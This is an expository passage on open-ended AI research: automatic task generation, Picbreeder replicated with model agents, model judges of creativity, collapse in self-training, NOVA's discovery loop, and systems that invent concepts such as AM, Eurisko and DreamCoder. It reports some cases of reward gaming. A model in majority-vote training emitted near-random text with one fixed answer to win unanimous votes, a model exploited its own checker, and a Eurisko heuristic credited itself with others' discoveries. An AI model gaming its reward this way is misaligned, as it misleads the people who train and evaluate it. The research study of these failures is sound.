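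From three starting tasks, the system produced obstacle courses with moving platforms, games with moving targets and a restaurant where the robot clears dishes from tables. In a run of 200 rounds, the researchers skipped the training to save time and assumed that the robot always succeeded. In one of the shorter runs with real training, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed six. The check for interestingness rejected only one task, so most of the selection happened when the model first proposed tasks.

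OMNI-EPIC comes closer than the other methods to having its own evaluator, because it writes a new reward and a new success test for every task. In a study with 50 participants, people agreed with these tests 72.7% of the time about whether the robot had succeeded. The judgment of what is interesting also changes in a limited sense, since a task that seems new early on becomes repetitive once the archive contains ten like it. But the standards behind that judgment are in the language model's weights, which the archive cannot change.

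Faldor and colleagues tested whether that taste mattered by removing every request for interesting tasks. The resulting system produced a less varied set of tasks, and so did a version without an archive. They also counted the tasks that the robot learned and that a language model judged interesting, and this count kept rising for as long as their resources allowed them to continue. That evidence is weaker because a language model's judgment of what is interesting both guided the search and helped measure its success.

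Intelligent Go-Explore, a related system from the same laboratory, uses GPT-4 to decide which moments in a game are worth returning to. According to Science News' *Can we train AI to be creative?*, it won 22 of 25 games about collecting coins, while the competing methods won none. Those methods had no archive of earlier moments to return to, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage came from GPT-4's judgment and how much came from being able to go back.

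Other researchers told Science News that they admired the work but doubted it was fully open-ended. Jakob Foerster of Oxford said such systems can be only so inventive because their language models are trained on human data and then frozen. Julian Togelius of New York University called the models "super normie", though he thought this might help by favoring ideas that are new but not too new. Jeff Clune, who leads the laboratory, hopes that a growing library of stepping stones will eventually let such a system move beyond its human origins.

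### Picbreeder without people

Researchers can use Picbreeder to test whether a model's taste can replace people's, because there is a human record to compare with. Earle and colleagues rebuilt the site with vision-language models in place of its visitors.

At the start of a session, an agent sees 100 pictures from the shared archive and either picks one to breed from or starts from scratch. In each generation, it chooses parents from a grid of 15 pictures, and it finally publishes one picture with a title. Other copies of the model rate the published pictures from 1 to 5. Each run lasted 2,000 sessions, with ten agents working at once. The researchers ran every version six times, mostly with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

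The agents had slightly less freedom than people had. The researchers instructed them to evolve pictures that resemble familiar objects, and so supplied part of the standard for judging the pictures. When agents could decide when to publish, they published quickly and ended the session, often with near-copies of earlier pictures. The researchers therefore fixed sessions at 20 generations, close to the human average of 22.

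Earle and colleagues measured each archive in four ways. For recognizable objects, software calculated how closely the best picture in the archive matched each of 1,824 nouns. For visual variety, it chose 100 pictures as different as possible and calculated the smallest radius around them that includes all the rest. It did the same with one-sentence captions written by a model. The fourth measure, tree balance, is how evenly the family tree of pictures branches, and it is low if most pictures descend from a few favorites.

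| Who chose the pictures | Recognizable objects | Visual variety | Variety of captions | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| Agents, standard version | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| Agents, 25% random choices | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| Agents, no memory | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 | 0.305 |
| Agents, memory of ten steps | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 | 0.331 |
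| Agents, 10 personalities | 0.086 | 0.605 | 0.698 | 0.373 |
| Agents, 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |
| Random choice throughout | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |

The standard agents did almost as well as people at making recognizable objects, which they had been instructed to make. But their archives were hardly more varied than those produced by random choice. The agents tended to breed from the same pictures repeatedly, and produced dozens of slight variations on a fox or a fishbone.

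The agents and the people also reached a car by different routes. The agents first published an abstract bird and then three car parts: a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament. The people's car descended from a face, an eye and a frog. Earle and colleagues conclude that people take bigger leaps and end up with sharper pictures. This example compares only one pair of family trees, so it illustrates the difference but doesn't prove it.

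Replacing a quarter of the agents' choices with random ones made the archives more varied, and the pictures stayed just as recognizable. More randomness made the pictures blurrier. The agents kept returning to the same few ancestors, however much the researchers disturbed their choices in between.

Memory had a less predictable effect. Agents that could not see their previous step published many duplicates, and a memory of one step largely fixed this. With a memory of ten steps, the archives became less varied than random ones, and several runs filled up with nearly photographic images of soda cans seen from above. The researchers suspect that an agent with a long record of its own choices starts to reinforce them. Variety recovered when agents could see the whole session, but those agents were also told to publish something different from the archive, which may explain the improvement.

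To imitate a crowd, Earle and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 personality traits, such as acting like a bored teenager or searching for the yellow of a lemon rind. They gave each session one trait at random. With only ten traits, the agents kept to their own kinds of picture, and one looking for the color of terracotta repeatedly published plain reddish brown images. With 1,000 traits, an agent seldom found its own kind of picture in the sample and had to start from another agent's, which made the archive much more varied.

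The captions of these pictures varied even more than those of the human ones. However, 10–20% of the archive consisted of busy gray patterns that looked like nothing in particular. The researchers suspect that the models can mistakenly detect whatever they are checking for in such patterns and describe each one differently. If so, the variety score rose partly because the captioning model made the same mistake as the models that chose the pictures.

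The newer Gemini 3 Pro did not solve these problems. It did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro and kept returning to mushrooms. All of these models are well behind the best of late 2026, and a full-length run costs about $10,000, so nobody has yet shown how the strongest systems would do. Earle and colleagues also relied on their own judgment when they called the human pictures more evocative, and they suggest a study with human judges as a next step.

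### How well models judge creative work

If a model's judgments are to guide a search, they should at least roughly match people's. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared the two on 200 very short stories. People had posted half of them on a Reddit forum for writing exercises, and five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the rest. The language model Llama 3.3 and 115 readers, who did not know who had written the stories, rated them from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities.

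| Quality | Readers, human stories | Readers, AI stories | Model judge, human stories | Model judge, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |

Readers found the two sets of stories about equally creative. Llama, the model judge, preferred the AI stories on all 11 qualities and gave every one full marks for creativity. It seems to have preferred the style that AI models share. It wasn't favoring its own work, because it had written none of the stories.

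If every story got full marks, search software could not use the scores to choose which one to build on. The judge's scores did vary among the human stories, but they correlated only weakly with the readers' scores, with rank correlations of 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The judge's creativity scores most closely followed its scores for elaboration, or richness of detail, while readers associated creativity more with novelty, surprise and value.

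Formulas did no better at matching readers' judgments. The Creativity Index, which measures how much of a text's wording doesn't appear on the web, had a correlation of 0.07 with readers' scores for creativity. Perplexity, another common measure, is higher when a text is harder for a language model to predict, and readers slightly preferred stories with lower perplexity.

The study has weaknesses. Each story received only about 2.2 human ratings, and averages of so few are unreliable. If two readers' scores correlate at 0.3, for example, even a judge that perfectly captured what readers have in common would correlate at only about 0.68 with the average of two readers. Most participants were native Italian speakers, and Gemini translated the human stories into Italian, which may have hidden some differences in style. Llama 3.3 was also far from the strongest model available. These weaknesses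 don't explain why the judge gave the AI stories such uniformly high scores.

*Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu et al., 2025) compared similar measures on film plots, unusual uses of household objects, and research papers, using examples of each labeled creative or uncreative. The Creativity Index separated human plots (0.72) from AI plots (0.53) quite well, but accepted and rejected papers both averaged 0.71. The index detects unusual wording, so it can miss a very original idea written in ordinary sentences.

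The best model judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, sorted 51% of the plots and 54% of the papers correctly, when guessing would give 50%. The figure for plots slightly understates the judge's ability, because a plot had to score at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality to be classed as creative, and only three of the 300 did. On average, the judge rated the human plots higher than the AI ones, at 2.69 against 2.02, but there was no such difference for papers. The labels were also crude, since every AI plot counted as uncreative however good it was.

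The judges' inconsistency is harder to excuse. When the researchers asked whether a solution was unconventional instead of whether it was conventional, about 20% of the answers contradicted each other. Judging the same item three times gave the same result in only 40% of cases.

### Whether people agree any better

People disagree about creative work too. Lu and colleagues showed graduate students pairs of items from the same collections and asked them to pick the more creative one. Their choices matched the labels only 73% of the time. A model that disagrees with one person may therefore be no worse a judge than another person, and it is unreasonable to expect a correlation near 1.

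This is a good reply to anyone who expects a model to find the single right answer about creativity. It is less helpful for open-endedness, because the effect of errors on a search depends on whether all the judges make the same ones. If one Picbreeder visitor overlooked a promising frog, someone who liked frogs could still select it. When thousands of agents share one model's taste, whatever they all overlook is likely to disappear. Disagreement between judges can therefore help, and the 1,000 personalities restored some of it even though one model simulated them all.

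People's taste can also develop with use. A visitor who came to Picbreeder to make faces might breed a frog by chance and keep breeding frogs for the next month. In the replication, each session began with a fresh copy of the model, so an agent could influence later sessions only through the pictures and ratings it left behind.

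## Learning from one's own judgements

In the Picbreeder replication, a model selected which pictures survived, but the model never changed. Self-training updates a model on its own outputs after an evaluator has filtered or scored them. When the evaluator is the same model, a wrong judgement can change the weights in a way that makes further wrong judgements more likely.

Developers try this anyway because correct answers are expensive, and for unsolved problems nobody has them.

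### The generation-verification gap

A model can learn from itself if it is better at checking answers than at writing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this condition into a number. Let $f$ be the model that writes the answers and $g$ the model that checks them. The generation-verification gap is

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

where $J$ is the true average quality of a set of answers, $\hat u_g$ is the score that $g$ gives each answer, and $f[w(\hat u_g)]$ is what remains after filtering or reweighting by that score. In self-training, $f$ and $g$ are the same.

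Suppose a model writes 100 answers and 30 are correct. It then checks them and keeps 40, of which 20 are correct. Accuracy has risen from 30% to 50%, so the gap is 20 points. If it had kept 40 at random, about 12 would be correct and the gap would be zero.

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question and had the same model check them.

| Task | Model | Accuracy before filtering | Gap in points |
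|---|---|---|---|
| Small sudoku puzzles | Qwen-2 7B | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| Small sudoku puzzles | Qwen-2 72B | 8.8% | 17.0 |
| Trivia questions | Qwen-2 7B | 29.1% | 0.8 |
| Trivia questions | Qwen-2 72B | 41.5% | 0.3 |

Checking a trivia answer takes the same knowledge as giving it, so a model gains little from filtering its own answers. Checking a sudoku grid only requires looking for repeated numbers, but the smaller model couldn't do that reliably. The gap between a model's ability to check answers and its ability to produce them therefore depends on the model as well as the task.

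Retraining on the filtered answers can turn the gap into a lasting improvement. When Song and colleagues did this repeatedly with school math problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, for models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models' answers also became less varied. The models were more likely to solve a problem in a few attempts, but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. The researchers suspect that the models rated rare correct answers as wrong, so retraining made them stop producing those answers. That loss would be serious for an open-ended process, because much of its novelty would come from rare answers.

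### Grades, votes and confidence

Weizhe Yuan and colleagues introduced self-rewarding language models in 2024. Such a model grades its own answers and is trained to prefer those with higher grades. Models can grade their own answers generously. When Song and colleagues asked models to score their own answers from 1 to 10, every model gave 10 most often.

Majority voting avoids grades. The model solves a problem many times, and the software treats the most common final answer as correct. Each solution earns

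$$r(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if its final answer matches the majority} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Treating a model's most common answer as correct works if its mistakes scatter over many answers while its correct solutions agree. For example, if 14 of 32 solutions give 12 as the answer and no other answer appears more than five times, 12 is probably right.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used this reward to train a 7-billion-parameter math model. The model's accuracy on competition problems outside the training set peaked at about double its starting level. With two of their three training sets, training on votes did as well as training on the true answers.

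The third set, DAPO, contained 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy at first rose as fast as it did in training with true answers, but it peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at roughly three quarters of the level that training with true answers eventually reached. Then it collapsed, while the reward jumped toward its maximum. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question, which earned the full reward because every vote was now unanimous.

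Other methods reward confidence, measured from the model's token probabilities. They don't need final answers that can be counted, so they could in principle apply to essays as well as equations. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared four confidence rewards with majority voting on a 1.7-billion-parameter model in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* All five improved performance at first and later reduced it, but they failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer produced very short answers, because each extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty per token produced repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Performance declined most slowly with majority voting and a measure called self-certainty. Even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

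### How errors feed back

He and colleagues explain the early gains and the later collapse by the same process, which they call sharpening. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives its current majority answer. If training could fully optimize the reward, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the current model, the new probability would be

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

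Suppose $e^{1/\beta}$ is 2, and the model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time and the right one 35% of the time. Three such updates raise the probability of the wrong answer to 57%, 73% and then 84%, and lower that of the right answer to 9%. An actual training step moves the probabilities in the same direction, but only part of the way. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a similar result, in which the probability of the model's most likely answer approaches 1 whether or not that answer is true.

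Self-training sometimes corrects a wrong majority answer, which it could never do if sharpening acted on each problem separately. When He and colleagues trained the model on six problems for which its favored answers were mostly wrong, it began to solve two other problems that it had previously got wrong.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by looking at whole batches of problems. Each training step combines the signals from many problems into one change to the weights. In the models they measured, a problem's own signal caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, so a wrong label did little harm by itself. Wrong labels mattered only if many of them pushed the weights in the same direction.

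They tested this by corrupting true labels and measuring how well the resulting update matched the correct one, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Flipping 20% of the labels at random left the match at about 1. Flipping the same share by a rule that marked long correct answers as wrong and short incorrect ones as right cut it to 0.29. Flipping 31% by that rule made the update point slightly the wrong way. The errors from majority voting behaved like the random ones.

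True labels still led to better results than voting over a whole run. At the start, the model's majority answer was correct on 74.7% of 500 held-out problems. After 20 steps, it was correct on 77.2% with voting and 84.5% with true labels.

The number of training problems also matters, in an unexpected way. He and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed and found that runs with 128 problems or fewer stayed stable, whereas runs with 512 or more collapsed. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, attributes this to habits that affect every answer, such as a slight preference for the number 0. Each problem gets only a small share of the training, so with more problems the model takes longer to settle on separate answers. A shared habit, however, collects reinforcement from all of them at once. In Ding's simplified model, the habit wins when the number of problems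 exceeds

$$N_c \simeq \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 G}$$

Here $\delta$ is the size of the random lean that starts the habit, $\lambda$ is how strongly the habit affects each answer, and $G$ is larger when the model starts less certain. Doubling $\lambda$ divides the critical number by about four. In a small transformer, Ding prevented collapse entirely by removing the shared direction from the network's output, and restoring that direction brought collapse back.

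Wilson and colleagues found that errors cancelled out, whereas Ding found that they accumulated. Both can be right, since Wilson and colleagues studied only the first 20 steps. Even over the nine steps for which they tracked the total error, it grew slightly faster than it would have if the errors had been random.

### Attempts to prevent collapse

The simplest remedy is to stop training before collapse. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO dataset with true answers and stopped training when accuracy on it peaked. They also delayed collapse by training only on the easiest third of the problems, which they could identify without true answers by finding those where a large majority of the model's answers agreed.

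Another of their remedies was to take all the votes from a frozen copy of the original model, so that training could not corrupt the labels. This was stable and worked about as well as voting with the current model. Wilson and colleagues, however, found frozen labels nearly as accurate as fresh ones but much less effective at moving the model in the right direction.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that the accuracy of the votes falls steadily before the collapse, and that hiding the wrong votes keeps training stable. This requires knowing which votes are wrong, so the proposed method acquires true labels for some of the problems. *SpeCal* (2026) instead keeps the self-generated rewards and adjusts for how reliable each training signal seems to be. Ding tried a bonus for varied answers across a batch. It stopped the model from giving the same answer throughout the batch, but the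 collapse then took another form and accuracy still suffered.

A model's earlier training may matter more than any of these adjustments. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that failed to improve with self-made rewards. It improved with these rewards after they had trained it on more mathematical text and on solutions with the reasoning written out. Training on final solutions alone did not work.

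He and colleagues also tried Countdown puzzles, whose solutions are much harder to find than to check. The player combines given numbers to reach a target, and checking the result takes only arithmetic. The model judged its own solutions, and its accuracy kept improving without a collapse. Around step 200, its judgments became less accurate as it learned to exploit its own checking, but they then recovered. This is encouraging, though it covers only one kind of puzzle. Absolute Zero avoids such exploitation by having Python check the answers.

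### Model collapse

Researchers also use the term "model collapse" for a failure that can occur without any reward. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models can deteriorate when each generation trains on text or images produced by the one before.

Variety can disappear by chance when each model learns only from pictures made by the previous one. Suppose 1% of the original pictures show otters, and a model that has learned this frequency produces 100 pictures for its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them shows an otter. If none does, a successor that copies the frequencies exactly will never draw one, and neither will any later model. The rarer something is, the more likely it is to be lost this way.

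Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that keeping the original data alongside the generated data can reduce the damage. The original data acts as an anchor, a fixed outside reference that keeps a self-changing system from drifting.

### The NOVA loop

Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, ask what such a system could discover if it kept going indefinitely. Their mathematical model repeats four steps:

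1. **Generate.** The system samples candidates, such as proofs, from its current distribution $Q_t$.
2. **Verify.** A verifier accepts or rejects each one.
3. **Accumulate.** Accepted candidates enter an archive.
4. **Retrain.** The archive changes the distribution to $Q_{t+1}$.

The retraining step follows the rule

$$Q_{t+1}(x) \propto \Big( e^{\eta s_t(x)} \cdot B(x)^{\lambda} \cdot Q_t(x) \Big)^{1/(1+\lambda)}$$

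The score $s_t(x)$ might be 1 if $x$ is in the archive and 0 if it isn't. The number $\eta$ sets how strongly training favors high scores, and the sign $\propto$ means the results are then scaled to add up to 1. The anchor $B$ is a base distribution that retraining never changes, such as the original model's output, and $\lambda$ is the anchor's strength.

Without an anchor, $\lambda$ is 0 and $B$ drops out. Suppose proof A is in the archive, proof B is valid but undiscovered, and both are equally likely at first. If $\eta$ is 1, every round makes proof B about 2.7 times less likely relative to proof A, so after ten rounds proof A is about 22,000 times more likely. If the system generates one candidate per round, there is at least a 30% chance that it will never find proof B, even if it runs forever. Training then gives proof A a permanent advantage because the system happened to find it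 first, an effect Avestimehr and colleagues call lock-in.

With an anchor, old advantages fade a little each round. Avestimehr and colleagues prove that every probability then stays within fixed limits:

$$e^{-C}B(x) \le Q_t(x) \le e^{C}B(x), \qquad C = \max\left\{C_0,\ \frac{\eta L}{\lambda}\right\}$$

$L$ is the largest possible difference between two scores, and $C_0$ measures how far the system starts from the base. If the system starts at the base, with $\eta = L = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, then $C$ is 2. In that case, the probability of a proof that starts at 1% can never fall below about 0.14%, so the system keeps getting chances to find it.

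But anchoring only preserves what the system could already reach. The rule multiplies powers of $Q_t(x)$ and $B(x)$, so a proof with zero probability in either one stays at zero. Language models give every string some probability, but the upper limit causes nearly the same problem. With $C$ equal to 2, a proof that starts with probability $10^{-46}$ can rise to at most about seven times that, which is still too unlikely to find in practice. A weaker anchor lets good but unlikely proofs gain more probability, but it also lets undiscovered ones lose more. To reach something new, the system needs another source of candidates, such as mutation, a way of composing old results, or a person's suggestion.

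### The contamination trap

The retraining results don't account for mistakes by the verifier, which become more serious as easy discoveries run out. Suppose a system produces 1,000 candidates per round, half of them invalid. The verifier accepts every valid candidate and 1% of the invalid ones. For simplicity, no new result appears twice in a round.

| Per 1,000 candidates | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
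| Valid and new | 100 (10%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Valid but already in the archive | 400 | 499 |
| Invalid | 500 | 500 |
| Invalid but accepted | 5 | 5 |
| Invalid share of new acceptances | 4.8% | 83% |

The verifier is exactly as good as before, but five out of every six additions to the archive are now wrong. In general, the invalid share is about

$$\frac{\delta_t U_t}{r_t M_t + \delta_t U_t}$$

where $\delta_t$ is the false-positive rate, $U_t$ is the invalid share of the output, $r_t$ is the chance that the verifier accepts a valid candidate, and $M_t$ is the share that is both valid and new. To keep contamination below 5%, the late system would need a false-positive rate of about 0.01%, a hundred times lower than the early system needed. Retraining can make things worse, because the system learns to produce more candidates like the false ones it accepted.

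A formal proof checker such as Lean largely avoids this problem, but most fields have nothing comparable. Guidance from people can also help. If a mathematician's hint raised the share of new, valid results in the late system from 0.1% to 1%, the same verifier would accept five false results for every ten good ones.

In majority-vote training, the generator and the evaluator share weights. As the model collapses, it accepts a larger share of its own wrong answers (a higher false-positive rate). The NOVA equations let the false-positive rate vary but don't describe how training would change it, so they may understate the danger of self-scoring.

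### The cost of further discoveries

Even with a perfect verifier, discoveries become more expensive because the system keeps finding the same things. Avestimehr and colleagues assume that a few valid artifacts are common and most are rare, so that the $j$-th most common one appears with a probability roughly proportional to $1/j^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ greater than 1. After $S$ accepted valid outputs, the system has probably found most artifacts with a probability above $1/S$. There are about $S^{1/\alpha}$ of those. Turning this around, the cost of $D$ distinct discoveries grows as

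$$R(D) = \Theta(c\,D^{\alpha})$$

where $c$ is the cost of generating one candidate and $\Theta$ means "in proportion to, apart from constant factors". If $\alpha$ is 2, ten times as many discoveries cost about a hundred times as much. If $\alpha$ is 1.1, they cost about 13 times as much.

The law depends on the assumed pattern of common and rare artifacts. It also requires the valid share of the output and the verifier's acceptance rate to stay above some minimum. If either shrinks toward zero, the resources needed can grow faster. Anchoring helps because it carries the base distribution's pattern over to the retrained system, but the base must already have the assumed pattern.

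Avestimehr and colleagues also prove that an anchored system will eventually find every valid artifact, though this could take longer than the age of the universe. The proof assumes that there are finitely many valid artifacts, that the base gives each a positive probability, that the archive never loses anything, and that the verifier accepts no invalid candidates and gives every valid one a fair chance of being accepted.

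The exponent $\alpha$ describes one generator, not mathematics or science as a whole. Results that are rare for one base model might be common for a new one, so the law doesn't predict how fast a succession of better models will make discoveries. NOVA also treats discoveries as separate items in a space fixed from the start. As Avestimehr and colleagues acknowledge, this leaves out conceptual reframing, such as a new definition that makes many improbable proofs short enough to find.

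## Creating new concepts

Cao and Yang's vocabulary gap concerns new primitives, such as definitions that shorten many proofs. A new primitive can reuse an existing word, as when physicists gave the everyday word "force" an exact and lasting meaning.

### When a new primitive pays for itself

Almost any label shortens some description, so Cao and Yang set two conditions for a label to be useful. Let $F$ be a family of tasks, $\mathcal{L}$ the language in which a system writes its solutions, and $\mathcal{L}'$ the same language with a new primitive $\pi$ added. $L^B_{\mathcal{L}}(f)$ is the length of the shortest solution to task $f$ that a search with budget $B$ can find, or infinity if it finds none.

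Amortized compression requires that the primitive repay its own cost across the whole family:

$$L_{\mathcal{L}}(\pi) + \sum_{f \in F} L^B_{\mathcal{L}'}(f) < \sum_{f \in F} L^B_{\mathcal{L}}(f)$$

Feasibility extension requires that at least one task go from infinite to finite, so that the system can solve something it couldn't solve before.

Suppose the shortest program for each of ten tasks is 40 bits long. Every program contains the same 15-bit fragment twice, plus 10 bits of its own. If the system stores the fragment as a primitive that takes one bit to call, each program shrinks to 12 bits.

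| | Without the primitive | With the primitive |
|---|---|---|
| Ten programs | 400 bits | 120 bits |
| The primitive | – | 15 bits |
| Total | 400 bits | 135 bits |
| Possible programs of the required length | about 1.1 trillion | 4,096 |

With a budget of $2^{30}$ trials (about 1.1 billion), the system can test every 12-bit program but only one in a thousand 40-bit programs.

This looks like a clear success on both conditions, but any finite primitive that makes all ten tasks solvable would meet the compression condition. Without the primitive, the search fails on all ten tasks, so each counts as infinite, and any finite total is smaller. A million-bit primitive would therefore pass, as would a table of the ten finished programs, which is useless for any other task. The condition can also be too strict. If one task in the family remains unsolved with the primitive, both totals are infinite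 and even an excellent primitive fails.

The fix is to drop the budget from the compression condition and use each task's true shortest solution, however long it would take to find. The 15-bit primitive then saves 265 bits. The table fails the condition because it takes 400 bits to store and about four more to look up each answer. No algorithm can find the shortest program in general, but a system that has found a short solution can replace each use of the primitive with its full definition and use the resulting length as an estimate of the shortest solution's length.

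The system still has to find the primitive. Here it could try every 15-bit fragment with every 12-bit program, which takes $2^{27}$ trials for one task, an eighth of the budget. Each extra bit doubles the number of trials, so for larger primitives a system needs some way to narrow the search.

Cao and Yang imagine showing five apples, seven chairs and three people to a model that has never encountered mathematics. They ask whether the model would form the concept of number on its own and keep it for later, and answer that no current system does this. A program from the 1970s appeared to do something very similar.

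### AM and Eurisko

Douglas Lenat completed AM, the Automated Mathematician, at Stanford in 1976. It started with roughly a hundred elementary concepts, mostly about sets and lists, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb for creating and judging concepts. One heuristic was that if a test rarely succeeds, a less strict version may be more interesting. AM always worked on the task it rated most promising. It arrived at numbers, multiplication and primes, none of which Lenat had built in, and then stopped producing good new concepts.

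In 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown published an explanation titled *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. AM stored its concepts as short programs in the language Lisp. The program for testing whether two lists are equal compares their first elements, then does the same for the rest of each list. If a random edit deletes the comparison of elements, the program tests only whether the lists have the same length. This is close to the concept of number, because a list of five apples and a list of five chairs have the same length.

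AM benefited from its language, Lisp, whose basic operations are so close to mathematics that a small change to a short program often produces another meaningful idea. As AM moved from lists to numbers, its definitions grew longer, and random edits mostly produced nonsense. Cao and Yang conclude that some of AM's apparent creativity came from the encoding. In terms of the example above, people had given AM a language in which several excellent primitives were only a few bits away.

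Lenat also blamed the heuristics, which he had written for sets and which worked poorly in number theory. His next program, Eurisko, could therefore modify its heuristics as well as its concepts. It helped him design fleets that won a space-battle game's national tournament in 1981 and 1982, though he steered the search and discarded many bad designs.

Each of Eurisko's heuristics had a score that rose when it contributed to a valuable discovery. One new heuristic quickly reached nearly the highest possible score. Lenat found that it looked for valuable discoveries and added its own name to the list of discoverers. He had to put part of the code where Eurisko couldn't change it.

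Cao and Yang propose keeping a primitive in memory only if it continues to make solutions shorter or new tasks feasible, or if removing it makes the system perform worse. This test would catch the heuristic that only added its name to other heuristics' work, because removing it would not have made anything worse.

### DreamCoder and Stitch

DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues presented in 2021, looks for primitives in problems it has already solved. People give it a set of tasks and a small programming language, and it repeats three steps:

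1. While "awake", it searches for programs that solve the tasks. A neural network guides the search by predicting which functions each task is likely to need.
2. In the first part of "sleep", it looks for pieces that its solutions share, including pieces that become visible only after it rewrites the programs. It adds a piece to its library if that makes the library and the solutions shorter in total.
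3. In the second part, it trains the network on the solved tasks and on "dreams", which are problems it makes up by running random programs from the library.

The second step is amortized compression without the flaw, because it counts only tasks that the system has solved.

Starting from basic operations on lists, DreamCoder built a function that keeps only the elements that pass a given test. It used that function to find the largest element of a list, then the $n$-th largest, and finally to sort the list by fetching its elements in order of rank. This is a slow way to sort, but the task didn't require speed. Written with only the original operations, the same program needs 32 function calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimated that finding it by brute force would take more than $10^{72}$ years. In another experiment, the system worked on 60 physics formulas from students' revision sheets.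 It invented vector operations and could express 93% of the formulas after eight cycles.

These are real cases of feasibility extension, but in very small domains. DreamCoder can abstract only from tasks it has solved, so if it were given the ten 40-bit programs and no easier tasks, it would never get started. People choose the tasks, which in effect sets a curriculum. They also supply the starting language and the check on each answer.

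The search for shared pieces was also slow. Stitch, which Matthew Bowers and colleagues published in 2023, made it 1,000 to 10,000 times faster with about a hundredth of the memory, and its libraries compressed programs about as well or better. It starts with a template that has gaps and fills them one at a time. At each step, it calculates the most that any completed version could shorten the programs. If that is less than the best reduction found so far, it drops the template and all its possible completions.

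Stitch solves no tasks itself, so it can extend what is feasible only if some other search then uses its library.

### What training builds into a large model

Large models don't keep an explicit library, but training does create concepts inside them. Neel Nanda and colleagues showed this in 2023 with a tiny network, built like a language model, that learned addition on a clock with 113 hours. The training data contained only pairs of numbers and their sums, but when the researchers analyzed the network's weights, they found that it represented numbers as angles and added them by rotating around a circle. This is a counterexample to the strictest reading of Cao and Yang's claim that models inherit their concepts from the training data. However, the concept appeared during training that people were running, and the network had no way to name it or apply it to anything else.

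Such concepts may not be fit for reuse. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar and colleagues (2025) compared networks that Picbreeder's visitors had bred with networks that standard training had fitted to the same pictures. The networks produced almost identical pictures but had very different internal structures. In the bred network for a skull, changing a single weight could open the mouth or close an eye, and the two halves of the face shared one mechanism. In the trained network, changing a weight usually just smeared the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained version "fractured" because it stores one idea in several unconnected copies, and "entangled" because it mixes unrelated ideas.

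A fractured concept is a poor building block for new ones. If a network has learned symmetry separately for each side of each face, it has no general concept of symmetry to apply to a butterfly. But the clear evidence of fracturing comes from a few very small networks that draw one picture each. It is a hypothesis that large language models have the same defect, and their success in mathematics suggests that at least some of their concepts transfer quite well.

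### Keeping a concept

A model can also form a concept while it works on a problem, without any change to its weights. In May 2026, an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Erdős, and the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan thinks it introduced some small new abstractions on the way. But unless someone saves such an abstraction, it is lost when the context window is cleared, and the model has to invent it again the next time.

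The simplest remedy is a store outside the model, like Voyager's library of programs. In 2025 Mirac Suzgun and colleagues built Dynamic Cheatsheet, which let GPT-4o keep notes from one problem to the next. On the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 10% to 99% once it had written a Python program for the puzzle and started reusing it. The program was not a new idea, however. Such notes also help only when the software retrieves them at the right moment and the next problem resembles the last. Cao and Yang add that a store needs regular pruning, or it fills up with near-duplicates.

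They therefore want the most useful primitives to end up in the weights. But continual learning has two well-known difficulties. One is forgetting. When Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta trained a model on new facts in 2025, its score on a set of older questions fell by 89%. It fell by only 11% when they updated just the few memory slots most relevant to the new facts. The other is that networks gradually get worse at learning. In 2023 Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues reported that a network's accuracy on new image tasks fell from 89% early in a long sequence to 77% on the 2,000th task. Periodically resetting a few little-used units largely prevented this.

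SEAL, which Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT introduced in 2025, lets a model write its own training material. The model reads a passage, writes what follows from it, and trains on what it wrote. It then answers questions without the passage. The researchers rewarded the model for writing material that led to better answers. Accuracy reached 47.0%, compared with 33.5% after training on the passages alone and 46.3% after training on material that the much larger GPT-4.1 had written.

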